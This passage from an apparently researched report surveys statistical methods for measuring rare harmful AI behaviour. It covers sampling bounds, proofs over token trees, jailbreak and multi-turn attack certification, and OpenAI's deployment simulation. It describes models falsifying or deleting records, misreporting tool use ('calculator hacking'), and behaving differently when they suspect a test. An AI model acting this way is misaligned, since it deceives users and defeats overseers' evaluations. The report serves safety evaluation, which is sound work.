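Arief and colleagues get an upper bound with fewer tests by assuming more about the failures. Their method applies when situations can be ordered by severity, so that if a car crashes in one situation, it also crashes in any more extreme one. If the car survives a situation, all milder ones must therefore be safe. They train a classifier to mark out a failure region and enlarge it until everything outside it is known to be safe. The enlarged region includes all the real failures and probably some safe situations, so its probability is at least the true failure rate. Importance sampling can estimate that probability because the tester knows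 where the region is. A poor classifier makes the bound higher than necessary, but it remains a valid upper bound.

Nobody has shown that prompts have such an order. A blatant request for help with a crime may well be easier for a model to refuse than a subtle one.

### Searching for rare prompts

An estimate for one prompt doesn't reliably predict how a model will behave on others, even similar ones. Angell and colleagues had another AI model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but it was 19% for one rewording of that request.

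Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a testable version of the rare-prompt problem. They specified a population of prompts, such as random strings of Spanish tokens, and asked how often a prompt from it would make a model choose a particular next token. They used tiny models, with one to four layers, that always chose the most likely token, so all the randomness came from the prompts. They found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion prompts, then kept target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method they tested could use only 65,536 model runs.

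"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares two approaches to estimating how often a model produces a particular token. Importance sampling searches for prompts that produce the token, samples more heavily around them, and weights the results to correct for the oversampling. Activation extrapolation doesn't need any prompt that produces the token. In its main version, it records the model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, splits each record into two parts, and assumes that the parts vary independently. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the token.

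Importance sampling was more accurate, but it gives an estimate of zero if the search finds no example. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function in cryptography. The search would always fail because finding an input that gives a particular output is computationally infeasible, yet the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. A search might also fail to find misbehavior that occurs only when the input contains a secret password. Activation extrapolation could in principle handle such a case, but its estimate depends on the independence assumption, and Wu and Hilton tested it only on single tokens.

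Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, applied importance sampling to larger models and more natural prompts. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability. They made about 100,000 versions of each of nine math word problems by varying the names and numbers. Failures were concentrated in a few versions. In one problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures at low reasoning effort involved the fraction 2/7.

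Their sampler exploits this with the cross-entropy method. It starts with random versions, records which ones the model gets wrong, draws the names and numbers in those versions more often, and repeats this ten times. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, it needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling to get an equally narrow interval. On the other problems, the largest reductions were around 17-fold, and there was almost no reduction where failures were more spread out.

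Kim and colleagues report 99% intervals. They had run every version of each problem, so they knew the true error rates and could check the intervals by repeating each estimate 100 times. They then kept only the settings in which 98% to 100% of the intervals contained the true rate. A lab that doesn't know the true rate can't filter its results this way, and its sampler might miss a group of failing prompts without any sign of this in the results. When a model made no errors in a million runs, Kim and colleagues reported an exact binomial upper bound of 5.3 in a million. That bound doesn't depend on the sampler finding failures, because a sampler that has found none keeps drawing versions at random.

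### Forecasting from the worst prompts seen

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, wanted to predict from a small test how likely the worst prompt in a large deployment would be to produce a harmful behavior. They first estimated the probability p that each test prompt produces the behavior. These estimates are useful even when no output in the test is harmful, because they can distinguish a prompt with a one-in-10,000 chance from a less worrying one with a one-in-a-billion chance.

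They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to predict the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. Each prompt gets a score ψ = −log(−log p). If the tail of the scores has a common shape called a Gumbel tail, the score that one prompt in n exceeds lies on a straight line:

log(1/n) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line to larger n.

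As a simplified example with two points, suppose one prompt in 100 has a p of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least one in 10,000. When n grows tenfold, −log p (using natural logarithms) falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. A straight line means that it falls by a third with every further tenfold increase, to 6.1 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 4.1 for the worst in 100,000. These values correspond to probabilities of 0.2% and 1.7%. A thousand prompts that look harmless can therefore predict a serious problem among 100,000.

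Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how likely the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts was to produce a harmful answer. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence instead of any harmful answer. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but they were too low 34% of the time, and a 95% upper bound should be too low at most 5% of the time. The researchers list uncertainty estimates as future work. They tested only deployments with the same kinds of prompts as the evaluation.

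Angell and colleagues replace the fixed-sentence shortcut with importance sampling, which can estimate the probability of any harmful answer. They used it on 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, with good results. But the second group was only a little more than twice the size of the first, while a lab extrapolating from a thousand test prompts to a million users' prompts has to cover a thousandfold increase. The straight line also can't account for a kind of prompt that is missing from the test. If one user in 100,000 writes in a way that disables the model's refusals, the ten worst prompts out of 1,000 will probably show no sign of it.

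### Reaching a rare event in steps

Subset simulation, which engineers developed to estimate the failure rates of structures, breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If F₁, F₂, … F_m are increasingly severe events, each contained in the one before, then

P(F_m) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F_m | F_(m−1))

where P(F₂ | F₁) is the chance that F₂ happens given that F₁ does. Three steps with a chance of one in ten each lead to an event with a chance of one in a thousand.

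In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) built RareTrap, a tool based on this principle. It needs only a model's answers, so it works on commercial models whose weights are secret. One behavior they studied was over-generation, in which a model wastes computation by producing an extremely long output.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, they began with 1,000 random prompts. A tenth of the outputs were at least 878 tokens long. They kept those prompts and made small random changes to them, accepting a change only if the new output also reached 878 tokens, until they had 1,000 prompts again. A tenth of these led to outputs of at least 1,719 tokens, and in the next round a tenth reached 8,118. In the final set, about a third reached 20,000 tokens, the length they had chosen as severe. The estimate is

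0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

or about one prompt in 3,000. It took 3,700 runs, and direct sampling with as many runs would have found only one or two such prompts. The same procedure gave 1.3% for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting.

These figures describe a very artificial population of prompts. RareTrap uses a small "surrogate" model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into 40-token strings, and few users would write anything like them. Replacing the surrogate changed some estimates by a factor of up to 100. Eshra and colleagues call their results "controlled reference measures, not ... estimates of deployment prevalence". The results can be useful for comparing models on the same prompts. OpenAI's deployment simulation uses more realistic conversations but, as they point out, has trouble measuring very rare events.

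In four settings where Eshra and colleagues could also sample directly, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They make no claim about accuracy at lower probabilities, and they note that tied scores, such as several outputs of the same length, can bias the estimate. Results from other stepwise methods have varied widely between runs. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), the estimates in many settings had a spread larger than their average, and a few settings sometimes returned zero.

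Subset simulation also needs a score that rises as the search approaches the event. Output length works for very long outputs, but there may be no intermediate stages between normal behavior and deleting the records. If a harmful prompt looks ordinary until the model suddenly misbehaves, selecting for higher scores won't lead the search to it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies the steps to the model's internal activations instead of its prompts, but so far only for Wu and Hilton's single-token events.

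### Which methods give a bound

| Method | What it gives | What a valid upper bound would require |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | A valid upper bound | About 3/p clean, independent runs |
| Importance sampling with an altered model (Angell and colleagues; Yang and colleagues) | An estimate, with an interval that can be far too narrow | Evidence that the altered model covers every important kind of harm |
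| Importance sampling with some runs from the original model | A valid upper bound | At least as many runs as direct sampling, if some harms may be hidden |
| Enlarged failure region (Arief and colleagues) | A valid upper bound for some physical systems | An order of severity, which prompts may not have |
| Cross-entropy sampling (Kim and colleagues) | An interval, checked where the answer was known | Evidence that the sampler missed no group of failing prompts |
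| Activation extrapolation (Wu and Hilton) | An estimate | Proof of the independence assumption, or a limit on the error it causes |
| Extreme-value forecasting (Jones and colleagues) | An estimate | A tail that keeps its shape, and a margin for forecast error |
| Subset simulation (Eshra and colleagues) | An estimate for a stated population of prompts | Evidence that the steps lead to every severe case, and a margin for sampling error |

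Importance sampling is much better at providing lower bounds. Its estimate is never negative and equals the true rate on average, so it can reach 20 times the true rate in at most one test in twenty. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a valid 95% lower bound, even if the altered copy missed most kinds of harm. This holds as long as the grader raises no false alarms and the lab chooses the altered copy before drawing the runs it reports.

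For the model that deletes and falsifies records, an estimate of one in a million gives a lower bound of one in 20 million. The lab can get a tighter bound by counting only deletions, which all have the same weight in this example. It can then say with 95% confidence that the model deletes records at least 0.95 times in a million runs, and the total misbehavior rate can't be lower than the deletion rate. A thousand runs of the altered copy would be enough to refute a claim that the model misbehaves less than once in ten million runs.

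If the lab also had 500 clean direct runs of the same scenario, its upper bound would be 0.60%, more than 6,000 times the lower bound. The true rate of ten in a million lies between the two bounds. Further runs of the altered copy would measure the deletions more precisely, but they probably wouldn't reveal the falsifications or change the upper bound.

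## What certified bounds guarantee

Researchers use the word "certified" both for bounds proved for a written specification and for bounds that sampling supports at a stated confidence level. The lab's 95% lower bound on deletions is the second kind and could still be too high, whereas a sound proof has no error rate. Some papers combine the two methods, so a reader has to check which steps rest on proof and which on sampling.

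### Adding up the harmful replies

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. All the possible replies to a prompt therefore form a tree, where each branch adds a token. The probability of a reply is the product of the token probabilities along its path. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses this tree to prove a lower bound on the chance that a model answers a given prompt harmfully.

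Suppose a model starts its reply to a harmful request with "Sorry" 98% of the time and with "First" 2% of the time. A search finds a harmful reply that follows "First" one time in ten, so this reply has a probability of 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.2%. It also finds a harmful reply that starts with "Sorry" and has a probability of 0.05%. Together they come to 0.25%. The true rate is the sum over all harmful replies, including those the search missed:

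Σ P(harmful replies found) ≤ Σ P(all harmful replies) = true rate

Probabilities can't be negative, so the missing replies can only raise the total. The true rate is therefore at least 0.25%, no matter how many replies the search missed.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and replies of 128 tokens, the tree has about 10^640 paths, far too many to search in full, so Nazeri and colleagues steer the search. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies from a model without restrictions, and use the difference between the average internal activity that each set produces as a "harmful direction". They score each unfinished reply by multiplying its probability by a measure of how closely its internal activity points in that direction. The search repeatedly takes the reply with the highest score and adds a branch for each of its 10 or 20 most likely next tokens. When the grader flags a partial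 reply, the search adds that branch's probability to the total and stops extending it. This assumes that nothing the model writes later can make a flagged reply harmless.

A badly chosen direction wastes effort but can't make the bound false, because the sum uses the model's real probabilities. The importance sampling estimates in the previous section lacked this protection.

The table shows results at temperature 1 (the model's unmodified randomness), with 20 candidate tokens per step. Each method could generate 1,000 tokens in total.

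| Model and request | Flagged in ordinary sampling | 95% interval from sampling | Proved lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, ingredients of an explosive for peaceful use | 0% | 0% to 28% | 3 in 100 trillion |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ingredients of an explosive for a bomb | 0% | 0% to 5.2% | 4 in 10 million |
| Llama 3.1 8B, the same request | 0% | 0% to 6.8% | 2 in 10 million |
| Llama 3.1 8B, methods of robbing a bank | 2.5% | 0.06% to 13% | 8 in a billion |
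| Llama 3.1 8B, tools for hacking a neighbor's Wi-Fi | 10% | 2.7% to 24% | 6 in 10 quadrillion |

In the first three rows, sampling found no offending replies, so it couldn't rule out a rate of zero. The proof rules it out and produces offending replies that a developer can use to retrain the model. In the last row, the proved bound is true but nearly useless, since sampling already puts the rate above 2.7%, tens of trillions of times higher. The bound also depends heavily on the search settings. For Llama 3.1 8B and the bomb request, cutting the candidates per step from 20 to 10 lowered the bound from 2 in 10 million to about 1 in 10^17.

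### Why the proved upper bound is weak

To prove an upper bound, the search has to account for the replies it hasn't examined, and any of them might be harmful:

upper bound = harmful probability found + unexplored probability

If the search has covered 40% of the probability and found 0.01% to be harmful, the true rate lies between 0.01% and 60.01%. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would require covering at least 99.9% of the probability. Nazeri and colleagues' search is badly suited to this because it prioritizes unlikely harmful branches and leaves most ordinary refusals unfinished.

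In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) search the same kind of tree for both bounds. Their tool always extends the most probable unfinished reply. They prove that no other method that extends one partial reply at a time can resolve everything above a given probability in fewer steps. They tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts per task. In some prompts, the model had to continue toxic text after a jailbreak. For Gemma-3-12B, the proved lower bound on the chance of a toxic continuation averaged 68% and the upper bound averaged 97%. For Qwen3-4B, the averages were 9% and 32%.

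These intervals can be narrower than the ones sampling gives for the same amount of compute. For Gemma, the proved interval took about 595 steps per prompt, each of which computes the probabilities for one next token. Sampling would produce about 18 full-length replies in the same number of steps. If 15 of them were toxic, the Clopper-Pearson interval would be 38 points wide, while the proved interval is 29 points wide and needs no confidence level.

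But the replies had at most 32 tokens. If a model's most likely token has a probability of 90% at every step, its most likely 32-token reply has a probability of 3.4%. Its most likely 500-token reply has a probability of about 1 in 10^23, so even a huge number of replies would cover almost none of the total probability. Wadhwa and colleagues name this as a limitation.

They partly avoid it for models that reason at length before answering, by sampling the reasoning and proving bounds only for the short answer that follows. In one experiment, two models drafted code in their reasoning and then gave a final version. In 22% of the cases where one model's draft passed the security check, the final version still had a proven chance of more than 10% of failing it. For the other model, the figure was 49%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have missed these risks.

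### Certificates for many prompts

Each of these proofs covers a single prompt, so testers return to sampling when they want to cover a population of prompts. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming language for writing sampling tests. The tester builds a graph of related items, such as questions or objects on a road, and writes a short program that picks items at random and turns them into a prompt. Lumos runs the program many times independently, has a grader judge each response, and computes an interval, usually Clopper-Pearson.

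In one test, two small models that read images answered a question about each road scene generated by a driving simulator. Every 95% confidence interval came from 200 samples.

| Question | Model | Correct in clear weather | Correct in heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava | 89% to 96% | 50% to 62% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 78% to 88% | 3% to 10% |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Llava | 19% to 30% | 58% to 71% |
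| Is it necessary to stop? | Qwen2-VL | 49% to 61% | 79% to 90% |

The guarantee covers further scenes drawn by the same program. The intervals are 7 to 15 points across the whole experiment, so 200 samples are plenty to show that rain changes the answers.

The grader compares each answer with the expected "yes" or "no", so a cautious error counts the same as a dangerous one. Chaudhary and colleagues describe Qwen2-VL's right turns in the rain as unsafe at least 90% of the time. But the road was always clear for the turn, and in the example they show, the model erred on the side of caution by advising against turning because of poor visibility. Llava made a potentially fatal error in another scene, where it said there was no need to stop for a barrier straight ahead.

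Lumos can also combine the two meanings of "certified". One privacy test used prompts with random jailbreak instructions to try to make a model reveal an email address. For each of 50 sampled prompts, BEAVER proved a lower and an upper bound on the chance of a leak. Lumos averaged these bounds and added a margin for sampling error, so the result holds at 95% confidence over prompts. Averaged over ten such tests, the leak rate was between 24% and 48% for Qwen-3 4B and between 10% and 61% for Llama-3.2 3B. These intervals are wide because they account for both unexplored replies and sampling error.

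With one ordinary reply per prompt, both models' intervals were only 1% to 6%. Chaudhary and colleagues explain that the ordinary replies used the models' default method of choosing tokens, while BEAVER uses the raw probabilities. Default settings often make unlikely tokens even rarer. The two results therefore describe different quantities, even though the weights and prompts were of the same kind.

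Wadhwa and colleagues instead bound the share of prompts that are risky, meaning that the model provably has more than a 10% chance of breaking the rule. From 300 sampled prompts per task, they conclude with 95% confidence that, for every model they tested, at least 42% of the prompts in their privacy population are risky. They count prompts that BEAVER couldn't settle as not risky, so this lower bound stays valid when the search runs out of time.

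### Certificates for conversations

A model that refuses a harmful question may answer it after a few milder ones. In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) certify the risk over whole conversations. They took 68 harmful goals in chemistry, biology and cybercrime, had AI models write 100 milder, related questions for each, and linked questions with similar but not identical meanings. A random conversation has five questions, chosen in one of four ways. One picks questions at random and sometimes puts a jailbreak in front. Another moves toward the harmful goal after the model answers and away from it after a refusal.

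For each goal and each way of choosing questions, the team sampled 50 conversations, had GPT-4o judge whether each led to a catastrophic answer, and computed a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval. The table gives the median lower and upper bounds across goals.

| Model | Chemistry and biology, random questions with jailbreaks | Chemistry and biology, adaptive | Cybercrime, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.5% to 14% | 0.5% to 14% | 0% to 7% |
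| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1% to 11% | 0.1% to 11% | 20% to 47% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3% to 21% | 10% to 34% | 32% to 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55% to 82% | 21% to 49% | 54% to 81% |
| Mistral Large | 55% to 82% | 45% to 74% | 57% to 83% |

The intervals are 7 to 29 percentage points wide. Each 95% guarantee applies to only one goal, and the median across goals has no confidence level of its own. The lower bounds are alarming for several of these models, which date from 2024 and 2025. The upper bounds are less informative, because the upper bound is at least 7% even after 50 clean conversations.

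These certificates describe an average over random conversations, but a determined attacker looks for the worst one. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) try to bound the worst case in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*. If a model stays safe in any single turn with a probability of at least p, whatever the attacker does, it stays safe for k turns with a probability of at least p^k. If p is 95%, this lower bound is about 60% after ten turns and 8% after fifty.

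They hope to slow this decline with a property they call safety persistence, which requires that in each turn, with probability at least β, the conversation stays safe and keeps most of its distance from unsafe territory. The bound is then β^k, which they present as an improvement when β is greater than p. But by their own definitions, β can't exceed p if p is the true worst case, because keeping the distance includes staying safe. The method can only improve on an estimate of p that was too low.

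Liu and colleagues also estimate β by sampling, so their experimental bounds are not fully proven. The guarantee in those experiments covers an attacker who changes at most five characters of a message, but not one who steers the conversation by its meaning. When they simulated the second kind of attack, the models stayed safe more often than the bound required, but this is only evidence from tests.

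### Proofs about the network itself

All the methods so far run the model on particular prompts. Another approach is to use the network's weights to prove something about its behavior across a whole population of inputs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) for tiny one-layer transformers that pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The 151 models they trained were right 99.92% of the time on average.

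The simplest proof is to try all 64^4 (about 17 million) possible inputs. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations. Trying every input is infeasible for language, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 possible ten-token prompts.

Gross and colleagues shortened the proof by working out how the models do the task. The models attend much more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. A checking program can use this explanation to handle many inputs together. The program assumes that any part of the network the explanation doesn't cover has the worst possible effect on accuracy, so a wrong explanation weakens the bound but doesn't make it false. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a way to judge explanations, since a more faithful one should give a tighter bound and a shorter proof.

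| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Proved upper bound on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2^47 | 99.92% | 0.08% |
| Use the network's main parts | 2^25 | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2^21 | 70.2% | 29.8% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first, but its bound on the error rate is nearly 60 times the true rate. Gross and colleagues attribute this gap to small unexplained effects in different parts of the network. In practice these effects mostly cancel out or stay small, but a proof that doesn't account for how they combine has to assume the worst case. That worst case can grow quickly as components are added, which is discouraging for networks with dozens of layers. Chaudhary and colleagues consider verification from a network's weights incompatible with modern language models because it doesn't scale and loses too much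 precision.

### Graders, prompts and settings

Proofs and confidence levels both depend on the grader's labels being correct. Nazeri and colleagues mostly used word lists, and for nitroglycerin they flagged any answer that named one of three common acids. One flagged answer was wrong because it listed nitroglycerin itself, under its chemical name, as an ingredient. A search for flagged replies will find false alarms as readily as harmful ones. As with importance sampling, this matters most when rates are tiny, because a proved rate of 4 in 10 million could consist entirely of false alarms.

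People can correct a lower bound by reading the replies that the search found and removing the false alarms from the sum. An upper bound fails when the grader misses real harm, and nobody can read all the replies the grader passed. Wadhwa and colleagues answer that benchmarks and red teams rely on the same graders, so unreliable graders would undermine all of them. That is a fair defense when comparing proofs with other tests, but a proved rate of toxicity is still only a rate of high scores from one toxicity classifier.

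The choice of population matters just as much. In the conversation tests, DeepSeek-R1's interval for chemistry and biology was 55% to 82% with jailbreaks and 21% to 49% with adaptive questions, and neither population is a sample of what real users ask.

A certificate applies only to the system as tested. Lumos requires every tool and grader to behave the same way throughout, with no memory between runs. BEAVER's bounds hold for one set of weights, one maximum reply length and a temperature of 1. Seemingly minor changes can matter. When Nazeri and colleagues sampled Llama 3.1 8B's answers about Wi-Fi hacking, the grader flagged none at a temperature of 0.8 and 10% at 1.0. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a proof about the original weights no longer applies. For open-weight models, Wadhwa and colleagues suggest publishing the certified rate with the model, so that anyone who adopts the model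 can repeat the calculation with their own prompts.

### Comparing models under one specification

Certificates may still be worth having despite these limits, because they put every model through the same test. Wang and colleagues argue that bounds over a large space of conversations allow meaningful comparisons between models. This is true when the bounds are two-sided and the models' ranges are far enough apart not to overlap. Gemma-3-12B's average chance of a toxic continuation is at least 68%, and Qwen3-4B's is at most 32%, so Gemma is provably worse on those 300 prompts, as judged by that classifier.

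One-sided bounds aren't enough to rank models. On the bomb request, the proved lower bound on the rate of harmful replies is twice as high for Llama 3.2 3B as for Llama 3.1 8B, but the 8B model's true rate could easily be higher, because the search may have missed more of its harmful replies.

A ranking may also hold for only one population. With jailbreaks, DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large have identical median intervals for chemistry and biology, but Mistral looks considerably worse on adaptive questions. Fiedler's biology tests also showed that a shared grader isn't necessarily fair to every model.

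Even a sound ranking doesn't show whether the best model is good enough. Nova Premier did best in the adaptive cybercrime test, with a median interval of 0% to 7%. At the upper end, about one conversation in fourteen would produce a catastrophic answer.

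## From the test to deployment

The lab's 500 clean runs put the rate of record deletion below 0.60% in office scenarios like the ones its staff wrote, with the tools they supplied. The model could delete records more often than that in real offices, even if the bound is valid for the test.

Customers' tasks differ from the lab's scenarios. Suppose one customer task in ten involves payroll software, which none of the scenarios included. The test provides no evidence about those tasks, and in principle the model could misbehave on all of them. The upper bound for all customer tasks is then 0.9 × 0.60% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 10.5%. More runs of the same scenarios can't bring the bound below 10%.

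Customers' tools also differ from those in the test. Unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave, but a simulated file system may never time out or lose its connection, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study.

Finally, a model may behave differently when it suspects a test, even if it can't recognize tests reliably. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), a theoretical paper, points out that any cue correlated with testing is enough, such as a regularity in how testers write prompts. The model's behavior can depend on such a cue accidentally, because training made the model fragile, or strategically, because the model pursues different aims in testing and deployment.

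### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI tries to reduce all three differences by testing new models on conversations that users have already had. It calls the method deployment simulation.

1. Researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with an earlier model, after removing identifying details. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
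3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. AI graders with fixed instructions count each known kind. The share of replies they flag is the forecast for deployment.
5. After release, the same graders label real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast.

Williams and colleagues studied four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehavior, including forbidden content, such as hate, and misaligned actions, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business accounts, OpenAI's coding product and any conversation with an attached file, so the forecasts don't describe those uses.

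The study of GPT-5.4 was the strictest test. The team registered its forecasts before the release and revised them after it, on April 20, 2026, having made the simulation more realistic. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so the final forecasts were still blind to the outcome. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the team applied the method retrospectively.

### How accurate the forecasts were

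OpenAI's usual test for forbidden content reuses prompts that made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the usual test. With so few cases, the Clopper-Pearson intervals are wide, at 64% to 99.8% for the simulation and 25% to 81% for the usual test. Three of the usual test's six misses concerned extremist content, where it found no unsafe answers from any model and so couldn't predict a change. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in all three cases.

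Most forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 25.1 hateful replies per 100,000, and the graders later found 39.0. For help with violent wrongdoing, both figures were 15.9.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. To find the cause of such errors, they had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own real conversations. Because the model and conversations matched deployment, a perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from the simulated environment and not from changes in what users asked. Without the environment errors, the worst forecast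 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that its simulation generated replies with different software from the live product, and says it has since fixed this.

Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, it was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was not better (p = 0.66). Many rates had barely moved, which made the no-change assumption hard to beat. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. The method is therefore most useful for a model that behaves very differently from the last one, though a developer can't be sure beforehand whether its model will.

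Coding agents are harder to simulate. One session can involve hundreds of tool calls to files and services that have since changed, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead used another AI model to simulate the tools, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and tried to pick the real one. At first, it mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the simulating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The judge's error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This shows that the sessions looked realistic to one judge, which is weaker evidence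 than a forecast that proved correct.

Outside evaluators can't use OpenAI's private conversations. Using 100,000 public ones from 2023 and 2024 instead raised the average error from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. That is a surprisingly small increase for such old data, but it may be larger for other developers' models, since the public conversations were also with ChatGPT models.

### Using past errors to set the width

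A forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 is a point estimate, and an error bar for sampling noise would not have reached 35.2. But OpenAI now has a record of how wrong its forecasts were, and a developer could use such a record to put an upper bound on its next forecast.

For each of n past forecasts, the developer divides the real rate by the predicted rate. If the next case is no different in kind from the earlier ones, each of the n + 1 cases is equally likely to have the largest ratio, so the chance that the new ratio exceeds all the old ones is 1/(n + 1). Statisticians use this reasoning in a method called conformal prediction.

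Williams and colleagues list 27 forecasts of the rate of forbidden content. In 18 of them, the real rate was higher than the forecast, which is the dangerous direction. The largest ratio of real rate to forecast was 4.0, for GPT-5.2 helping with violent wrongdoing (6.2 predicted, 24.9 found). The next ratio would exceed 4.0 with a probability of 1/28, or 3.6%, so a new forecast of 10 per 100,000 would get an upper bound of about 40, at about 96% confidence.

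Calculator hacking isn't among the 27, because it is a misaligned action. Adding it would raise the bound from 40 to about 210, but it is the worst case from the other categories, and adding it alone would bias the result against the method. The full record has 60 forecasts across three releases, which give 60 ratios, and the 95% bound uses the third largest.

A more serious problem is that the 60 forecasts aren't independent. One software fault can spoil many forecasts for the same release, just as one odd scenario can spoil ten runs. If only whole releases count as independent, the next release has a one in four chance of having a larger worst error than any of the first three. Three releases therefore support only 75% confidence, and reaching 95% would take 19. Even that confidence would apply only if the next model resembled the earlier ones. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming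 that their results would hold after a sudden change in what models can do, such as a new kind of tool.

### Misbehavior nobody has thought of

This approach can forecast only known categories of misbehavior. For unknown kinds, Williams and colleagues calculated a detection limit of 0.00286%, or about one reply in 35,000, for an audit of roughly 700,000 real replies after GPT-5.4's release.

The team assumed that the audit would find any new kind of misbehavior with at least ten examples in the sample, and that there were at most ten new kinds. A kind that occurs at the limit would appear in the sample 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The chance of missing at least one of ten such kinds is then at most 5%. The audit found nothing new, so if both assumptions hold, the team can say with 95% confidence that no new kind was more common than the limit.

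The 95% confidence level accounts only for sampling error. The only evidence that the audit detects every behavior with ten examples is one retrospective result, in which it would have caught calculator hacking, a fairly common behavior, in GPT-5.1 before release. The limit is also too high for severe harms. At a million replies a day, a behavior just below it would occur nearly 29 times daily. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could oversample risky conversations and correct for the oversampling, as in the rare-event methods above.

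### How often models suspect a test

Traditional tests are easy to recognize. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests or real use, it labeled as tests at least 98.9% of transcripts from each type of traditional evaluation and 5.4% of real conversations. Typical clues were exam-style questions and requests for a file named solution.py.

Asking the model whether it is being evaluated can prompt the suspicion, so the team also searched its reasoning for unprompted remarks. GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from alignment evaluations, depending on the type of evaluation, compared with 0.018% of samples from real conversations. In simulated deployment, both measures of awareness were within 2.6 times their level in real use, which is a strong argument for the method.

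Newer models suspect tests more often. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs of one test, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and a Chinese news report about it, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). A model can consider this possibility without believing it. When Anthropic audited the same model, it used a stricter definition and counted a transcript only if the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Its figure was 43%, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5 (cheema, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026).

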